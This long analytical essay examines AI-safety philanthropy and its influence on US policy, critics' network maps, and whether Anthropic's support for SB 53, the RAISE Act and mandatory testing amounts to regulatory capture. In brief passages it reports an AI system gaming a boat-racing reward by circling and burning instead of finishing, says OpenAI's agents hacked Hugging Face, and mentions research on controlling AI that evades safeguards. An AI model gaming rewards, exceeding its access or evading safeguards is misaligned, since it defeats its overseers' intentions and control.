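By March 2024, coverage had spread beyond donor-paid staff. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* targeted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom the Commerce Department was bringing into the AI Safety Institute, reportedly over objections from NIST staff. Christiano had put the chance of disaster at about 50% once AI systems match human intelligence. The article also targeted a report, for which the State Department paid $250,000, that compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons and proposed possible jail time for unauthorized AI development.

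In neither case had a donor placed someone in a government office. Christiano held a government job, so the complaint was about his opinions. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, said he was not an effective altruist. The Daily Beast replied by citing his long presence on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, and his past work with a research institute whose nature it could not establish. It also counted the head of the Federal Trade Commission as a sign of influence because she had put the odds of catastrophe at 15%. Under that standard, nobody who takes the risk seriously can show that they are independent of the movement. Beall had helped found Harris's firm, Gladstone AI, and had told VentureBeat two months earlier that it took no philanthropic money.

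The article includes a correction about RAND's part in drafting Biden's order. It also describes its subjects as believing that AI will become conscious and wipe out humanity, but the usual worry is about what AI systems can do, whether or not they are conscious.

That summer Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the story. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported that he asked agencies about anyone they had brought in under the 1970 Act to carry out the order. His letters went to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. The White House claimed to have completed more than 100 actions while hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and he reasoned that outsiders might have done some of the work. The question was fair, though his letter also named other possibilities,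 such as giving existing employees more work.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* accused "Big Tech companies" of funding the salaries of administration staff. But its two examples of people paying for staff were Schmidt and Moskovitz, wealthy individuals who had made their money in technology. Cruz's source on Moskovitz was a New York Post story about effective altruists "secretly" placing followers in the White House. Horizon published a list of its fellows on its website, and Cruz's staff later cited that page in the letter to RAND.

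### The Washington Examiner's cases

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article on Horizon repeated much of Politico's reporting but added details about the fellows' work. It counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not fit Cruz's portrayal of Horizon as a Democratic operation. It also identified two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls on advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favor. One supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. This seems to be typical. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable review for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished by then remained in policy or public service. To a donor this is a sign of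 success, but it also means that a foundation's choice of whom to train can affect the government long after its funding ends.

The article's most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. Many effective altruists would like the bill, but nobody has shown that the fellow worked on it, and Banks's staff did not answer when the newspaper asked. National security hawks also support export controls, so the idea need not have come from an effective altruist.

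In April 2026 the newspaper published another report, based on government records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, used the 1970 Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given that center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

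These records are the best documentary evidence in the coverage. They show that Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House and that the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Anthropic's letter came years after he began that work, so it shows that the company liked the policy, not that it had asked for it. The newspaper cautions that ties to the center do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them.

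Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also noted that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026. A notice on a Rutgers jobs site gave an August 30 deadline for applications and said applicants must be able to start full-time work in Washington by August 2027.

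## Is reliance on one main funder a weakness?

Most of the organizations in those stories shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It paid for the first Horizon fellows, financed RAND's work on advanced AI and supplied nearly all of the Georgetown center's early money. An opponent can therefore present very different groups as one network. Which strategies survive also depends partly on what the funder thinks works, and its main donors' politics limit whom it funds.

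### How concentrated the money is

Nobody publishes an official total for AI safety philanthropy. The fullest public attempt is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists 11 funders. Its entries for 2025 add up to about $550 million, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or a little over 70%. Its forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, with $1 billion, or 56%, from Coefficient. Many entries are guesses based on announcements and public grant lists, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. The figures exclude AI companies' own spending on safety.

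Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. If that $351 million replaces the bulletin's $400 million, the 2025 total falls to about $505 million and Coefficient's share is still about 70%.

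The share may have been much smaller in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450–750 million, and $168 million would be 22–37% of that. The $168 million may exclude policy grants, so the true share was probably higher. Coefficient concedes that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, make up "a concentrated share" of the field's funding.

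Washington groups vary widely in how much they depend on this money. Good Ventures supplied about 39% of Horizon's grants between 2022 and 2024, a much smaller share than Open Philanthropy once provided at the Georgetown center. RAND does most of its work for government and would survive without these grants. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, never won a grant from Open Philanthropy.

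### One map, hundreds of groups

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has done the most to turn shared funding into a political argument. She has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable disaster). According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she traces much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" is a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

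Money is not her only reason for treating so many groups as one project. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's founders always cared most about AI and used malaria nets to attract recruits. She quotes old forum posts in which prominent effective altruists advised keeping quiet about extinction in public. In one from 2012, MacAskill wrote that if the arguments about existential risk are right, it is a far more important cause than global poverty. The posts are good evidence that some leading figures wanted newcomers to hear about poverty first. But she also quotes members who objected to this, and none of the posts show who directs a Washington think tank ten years later.

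David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research in a November 2025 post on X. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said had spent $1 billion in "propaganda money". He also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

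In September 2026 a conservative data analyst who publishes as DataRepublican announced a network map. She had started it after a researcher who quit Anthropic called for a pause in AI development in a viral post. Others on the right had begun tracing the funding of groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In an essay the night before the map's release, DataRepublican argued that effective altruists treat extinction as an infinite loss, so any chance of it justifies almost anything, including alliances with Democrats and China. She also alleged that the people who build AI and the people who check it finance each other, and that effective altruists want it that way.

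Her argument about probability has some force, since philosophers in the movement have also worried about reasoning from very small chances of enormous losses. She grants that conservatives might reason the same way about risky virus research, and says the mistake is thinking anyone can calculate the future value at stake. But many people who fear AI think disaster is much more than a remote possibility, and a map of grants can't show how the people on it reason.

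In 2025, OpenAI looked for a different set of hidden backers by sending subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to seven nonprofits that had criticized it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the company wanted their communications about Elon Musk, who was suing it, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination."

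One of the seven, Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so it was reasonable to ask about its links to him. OpenAI also asked for its communications about SB 53, a California law on safety reporting, which has much less to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great." Many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. The donors on Weiss-Blatt's map were not Musk and Meta, so nonprofits faced two incompatible theories about who was behind them.

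### Does a shared funder mean coordination?

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. The map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as advocacy groups, and their funders disagree about policy. The fuller text of the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. Coefficient puts much of its money into technical research. When the Center for AI Policy sought support for strict legislation, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund backed it, but Open Philanthropy did not.

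Defenders also point out that the grants are public. Open Philanthropy listed the Horizon grant on its website, for example, which makes it hard to accept the claim in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) that Open Philanthropy's money was being "laundered" through Horizon. Tallinn's fund also publishes its recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* calculates from them that 86% of about $34 million, shared among 89 organizations, went to AI. But disclosure is incomplete, because Coefficient doesn't publish all its grants and the funder bulletin's compiler could not find out how much it gave to AI safety in the unpublished ones.

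A public grants database is also little help to a reader who comes across one of the grantees. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows at Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and other outlets. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and two other donors with links to effective altruism support the center. As with the Horizon fellows, donors can influence which subjects get attention without giving anyone orders, so shared funding is better evidence of that influence than of coordination.

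### What the $1 billion counts

Sacks's figure comes from Weiss-Blatt, and one of her posts on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, shows how she reached it. She started with two existing totals, $500 million and $883 million, and noticed that neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Adding it gave her roughly $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, which she summarized as "over $1 Billion." She doesn't say in the post what period either total covers.

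The $665 million is the value of cryptocurrency that Buterin gave the institute in 2021. Unlike grant totals, which measure what donors paid out, it measures what one organization received, whether or not it has spent the money. This gift makes up 57% of the smaller sum and 43% of the larger, and neither reaches $1 billion without it. Bankman-Fried is also a doubtful addition to the list of backers, since some recipients had to return his money.

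Still, $1 billion is about what these donors had given by the end of 2025. Coefficient committed $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone, slightly more than the lower of Weiss-Blatt's two starting totals. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million, without giving dates. By 2026 Coefficient expected to commit $1 billion in a single year.

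Sacks was wrong mainly about what the money buys. The biggest grants go to research:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organization that will study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.
- More than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards.
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

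These three grants, worth almost $300 million, date from 2026, after Sacks made his claim, but Coefficient describes similar technical work going back years. Lobbying gets far less, a few percent of all spending by rough guesses within the field, though private grants could raise that share. A few percent of the $550 million for 2025 would be $10–30 million.

The line between research and persuasion is not always clear. Think tanks write proposals as well as studying problems, and fellowships put people who worry about AI into government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that paying online creators to reach the wider public is a recent change. ControlAI, an advocacy group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show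 SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. So the effort to persuade has been expensive, but for most of the decade it was aimed at officials, academics and AI companies, not at the Americans in Sacks's poll. Zeff cites a study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe. A successful public campaign about extinction would probably have produced a different result.

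### Does industry spend more?

AI safety groups often answer that the companies opposing them have more money. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, technology executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a super PAC to support their industry. The PAC's backers might oppose groups like the center, but the sum is not in dispute. Meta also spends $26 million a year on lobbying, about as much as the whole AI safety field seems to have spent on direct advocacy in 2025.

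Industry is ahead in lobbying and elections, but AI safety donors have had the advantage in funding policy specialists. An observer quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows and staff members "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favor of groups linked to effective altruism. Total AI safety philanthropy in 2025 was also several times the size of the super PAC. A group that mentions only industry's advantage gives reporters a reason to bring up the donors' advantage in funding staff.

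### The lobbyists who ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4) lobbying group. It wrote a model bill that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if an audit fell short. By early 2025 it had ten employees and two lobbyists to cover all of Congress. That May its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations. The group needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough until the end of the month. It closed later in 2025.

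The money had disappeared quickly. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He says it took him about 80 hours to recruit an employee and one hour to raise the money for the salary. In 2025, eight potential funders turned him down or did not respond, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Those who gave reasons said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised them against funding the group.

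Green-Lowe was trying to save his organization, and he says nobody offered a specific criticism of its work. But the group hired too fast, some employees were wrong for their jobs, and two founding members left early. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) also aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations avoid making them. Open Philanthropy can't be responsible for all eight refusals.

Coefficient's preferences mattered because it had so much of the money. The center's whole annual budget was less than half a percent of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year, so the field had enough money to fund it. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient who posts online as lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years." His examples included export controls on chips and the network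 of government AI safety institutes. On that evidence, quiet work deserves more money than a public campaign for a strict law. But a funder who pays for little public lobbying will see few successes from it, whether or not it could work.

The network maps may make this caution worse. When critics treat every grantee as part of one operation, a mistake by an outspoken lobbying group can embarrass a university laboratory with the same funder. A grantmaker then has good reason to choose discreet organizations, even though discretion makes its critics suspicious.

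Coefficient has since put more effort into Washington, where it hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. That gets money out sooner, but it leaves a group's prospects depending on very few people's judgment.

### The donors' politics

In its 2025 appeal for other funders, Coefficient acknowledged that some conservative groups could do "influential and helpful work on AI policy" but "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures," its main funder. It added that right-of-center groups benefit from funders who are recognizably right of center. Republicans have controlled the White House and Congress since January 2025, so these groups are among the most likely to get a hearing there.

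Taking the money can also hurt the recipient. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, traces Tarbell's funding to Moskovitz and calls him "a left-wing tech billionaire" and one of the biggest Democratic donors in the country. A journalism fellow or a conservative policy analyst may have entirely different politics but still has to explain Moskovitz's donations, and in a Republican office doing so may take up most of the meeting.

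Many of Coefficient's grantees therefore want to keep its share of their budgets below half. This protects their reputations but slows their growth. For example, if a group has raised $2 million from other donors and won't take more than half its money from Good Ventures, it can accept at most $2 million from the foundation, however much the foundation would like to give. Each new dollar from other donors then lets the group accept another from Good Ventures, which is why Coefficient describes such gifts as having an implicit match.

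Coefficient estimates that it can recommend grants to outside donors that do two to five times as much good per dollar as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. It was asking those donors for money, so the estimate may be too high. If it is roughly right, good projects lacked funding partly because one foundation would not or could not provide it.

### New donors, new dependence

The funding base is widening. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, across all its causes. The funder bulletin forecasts that Longview's AI safety funding will grow from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, though this assumes the second half of the year matches the first. It also forecasts growth from $30 million to $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss foundation.

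Some of the money from other donors is less independent of Coefficient Giving (CG) than it looks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from CG's AI team in spring 2026, says the team was advising dozens of other AI safety donors. Those donors make their own decisions, but they get recommendations from the same staff. In the post's comments, a grantmaker on the team wrote that some good organizations still had budget gaps because they were trying to diversify their funding and "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money." The bulletin found few large donors new to the field.

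The main exception is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. The bulletin expects it to give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 65% instead of 56%, so more than half of the apparent diversification comes from an organization whose wealth depends on a leading AI company.

Employees of AI companies could soon add much more funding. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile account, estimates that if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, shares already pledged to charity could provide well over $100 billion across all causes. Coefficient is preparing for a large increase in giving but says it doesn't know how much will arrive or when.

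This worries people inside the movement too. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic's own people will apparently soon fund the organizations meant to oversee companies like it. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators doing this work need to be free to publish findings that could lower a company's value. If their next grant depends on shares in that company, their donors lose money when they do their job well. Moskovitz's past investment in Anthropic already raised a milder version of this problem.

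The new money would make it harder to call AI safety groups the project of one Democratic billionaire. It would also give DataRepublican's charge of circular financing a much stronger factual basis than it has now.

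## Is Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

Anthropic's critics say it warns about AI because it wants regulation that would burden its competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. The charge is weak when applied to the state laws Anthropic has supported, since they spare nearly every smaller company. It is stronger when applied to the mandatory testing that Anthropic proposed in 2026. Nobody has published documents that show the company's motive.

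### Why an industry might want regulation

The theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry "as a rule" obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation mainly serves the industry. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, which a company can rarely do alone. The companies that gain also have more reason to lobby than the people who pay. If a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and earns an industry $100 million, the industry will hire lobbyists and most consumers will never hear of the rule. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, although people now associate the idea with him.

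In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how moral campaigners fit in. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they made money when the legal sellers closed for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. They were sincere, and the two groups did not need to coordinate. So even if someone profits from a rule, the argument for it may still be sincere, and it may be right.

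Stigler's claim was too sweeping. An article in ProMarket says he "overclaims" with the words "as a rule." Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version that the economist Sam Peltzman defends. Requiring companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective protects patients, but large companies can afford the trials much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many small banks out of business. A safety law can therefore be worth having and still favor big companies, and how much it favors them depends on its details.

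### From Andreessen's cartel to a "DMV for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and his bootleggers were chief executives who wanted the government to protect a cartel of established AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the financial crisis. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he also had a financial interest in defeating the rules.

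Over the next two years OpenAI became less supportive of regulation, and Anthropic became the main target of the accusation. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child and turning on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, turning on the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." One of his examples came from an experiment that he and Dario Amodei described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had rewarded an AI system for its score in a boat-racing game, and it never finished the race because it could score more by driving its boat in circles and repeatedly setting it on fire.

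Clark's policy requests were modest by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about job losses, users' mental health and systems that pursue the wrong goals. He also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things." This comes closest to supporting the charge against him, though he was predicting a crisis and did not suggest inventing one.

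David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). He said the company agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a California law only because Congress was slow. He compared the law's disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine.

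A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that the California law exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also argued that tens of thousands of start-ups buy Anthropic's products, so damaging them "makes no sense for us." But many of those start-ups do not train rival models, and a company that wants its customers to do well may still want to weaken its competitors.

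Most people in the argument had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using one state to sneak in laws for the whole country. He had been a partner at Andreessen's firm.

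Sacks made the charge again in August 2026, after he had left the White House. As Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks and a guest criticized Anthropic on his podcast, and Amodei then wrote on X that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading developers, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI," comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He argued that new models would queue for approval while China went ahead without such limits.

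Sacks has also accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. This is separate from the charge of regulatory capture, because a frightening claim can advertise a product's power even if no law follows. But on Sacks's own podcast that month, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to data centers. Anthropic needs data centers as much as its rivals do, so if the warnings are marketing, they also hurt Anthropic.

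Sacks's capture charge combines three claims:

- Anthropic supports regulation for commercial reasons.
- The rules would help Anthropic.
- The rules would hurt its smaller rivals.

Anyone can check the claims about help and harm against the text of the laws.

### Whom the California and New York laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

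The computing threshold alone excludes nearly all start-ups. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million. A start-up that builds its product on Claude or adapts a free model has no obligations under the law unless it uses that much computing power itself.

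Suppose, though, that a start-up with $40 million in revenue raises enough money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025. The two companies would have these duties under SB 53:

| Duty | Start-up | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
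| Refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous channel for concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation of the reporting and safety rules | No | Yes |

The start-up's basic report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. An employee could sue the start-up for retaliation, but the state could not fine it for a late report. A company that can spend about $280 million on training can manage this paperwork.

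The law's fines are also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had cut that maximum from $10 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That test would have treated the start-up in the example much like Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that amendments the governor signed in March 2026 replaced it with California's revenue threshold for the heavier duties. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by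 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is stricter than California about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Lawfare reports that some start-ups disagree that a $500 million threshold spares them the burden of compliance. They could still bear some of it indirectly, for example if large customers demanded the same safety documents from every supplier. The exemptions could also change. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the thresholds every year, and its opening findings say that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft bill would add a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which could free the example start-up of even the basic duties.

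Based on the text of the two laws, the claim that they hurt smaller rivals is mostly wrong. The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for them is also mostly wrong. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only three weeks before the governor signed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 while Clark was publicly complaining that its fines could endanger smaller companies.

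### What Anthropic gains from them

Anthropic benefits from SB 53. Anthropic (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* that the law would formalize what it and many other leading companies already do. Such a law costs those companies little and keeps competitors from saving money by doing less. Anthropic argued that without the law, companies would have growing reasons to cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic also presents itself to customers as the careful AI company, and mandatory safety reports make it easier for them to compare it with its competitors.

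Most of this advantage would be over OpenAI, Google and other large companies, because the heavier duties do not apply to start-ups. Even over large companies the advantage is small, because by Anthropic's own account OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had already adopted similar policies.

Anthropic's earlier proposal would have covered more companies than California's heavier duties do. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* exempted start-ups but left the threshold open. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives suggested figures of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. A developer with $300 million in revenue could have fallen under those rules but is exempt from California's heavier duties. This is a small point in Sacks's favor, although a company of that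 size is not a small start-up.

Anthropic's response to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue those that did not. A company that wanted barriers to entry should have welcomed it, but Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop a planned regulatory agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. In 2025 the company still criticized the bill's "prescriptive technical mandates."

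Self-interest can explain this too, since Anthropic was weakening rules that would have applied to it. But Anthropic was lobbying for fewer obligations, as companies ordinarily do, whereas Sacks accuses it of frightening the government into imposing more.

### Mandatory testing and open models

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stronger rules. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* quotes an essay in which Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and said the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail safety tests. The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would have developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would review the results, and the government could stop a developer from releasing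 more models until the developer corrected a violation.

This is close to licensing, although a developer would not need a permit for every release. The framework also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court and forbidding it to act on its own estimate of a model's risk. Anthropic offers these limits as options, so the agency's power would depend on which ones Congress chose.

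The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small start-ups would remain exempt, but a well-funded new laboratory with few sales would be covered, even though it would have only the basic duties in California.

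The cost would be hardest on companies just above the threshold. If testing, outside evaluators and tighter security cost $25 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but about 0.04% for Anthropic. Kahn accepts that large companies can comply more easily, but answers that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison understates the risk in AI, where only a handful of companies compete at the frontier and losing one would matter far more than losing a restaurant.

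Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would face a bigger obstacle. The agency could act if an evaluation found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. If two equally capable models could help someone design a pathogen, the closed one could pass this test while the open one failed, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse such requests, watch for suspicious users and fix mistakes. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot do any of this reliably or take the weights back.

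That result may be right, because the open model would be more dangerous. It would also suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the company's position defensible in principle in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, but notes that it suits a well-funded developer.

The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to sign, and that Sacks suggested it was using safety to shield its business from competition. In an Anthropic post, Amodei denied ever seeking a ban on open weights. He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that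 has never been my goal."

He does support measures that would have some of the same effect. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Both measures would slow competitors like Moonshot. Amodei argues that an authoritarian government might otherwise build the most powerful AI, a worry that many national security officials share. Either commercial interest or sincere belief could lead him to support these measures, so his support is weak evidence of which one drives him.

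### Funders, allies and rivals

The company's ties to AI safety donors add to the suspicion. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Some of the main funders of groups that call for AI regulation have therefore had a financial or family interest in a company that such regulation might help.

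This is a conflict of interest, and groups with those funders should disclose it when they praise Anthropic. But the conflict is poor evidence that Anthropic directs the groups. The speed limits and off-switches that Tallinn favors would probably reduce the value of any leading AI company, and a donor who cared only about his Anthropic shares would not pay people to campaign for these measures.

Supporters of SB 53 also included labor and civil society groups that stood to gain nothing from Anthropic's success. Yandle would have called them "Baptists", who support a regulation on moral grounds, as opposed to "bootleggers", who profit from it. Their support does not rule out that Anthropic was a bootlegger, but it does show that the law had support independent of the company's interests.

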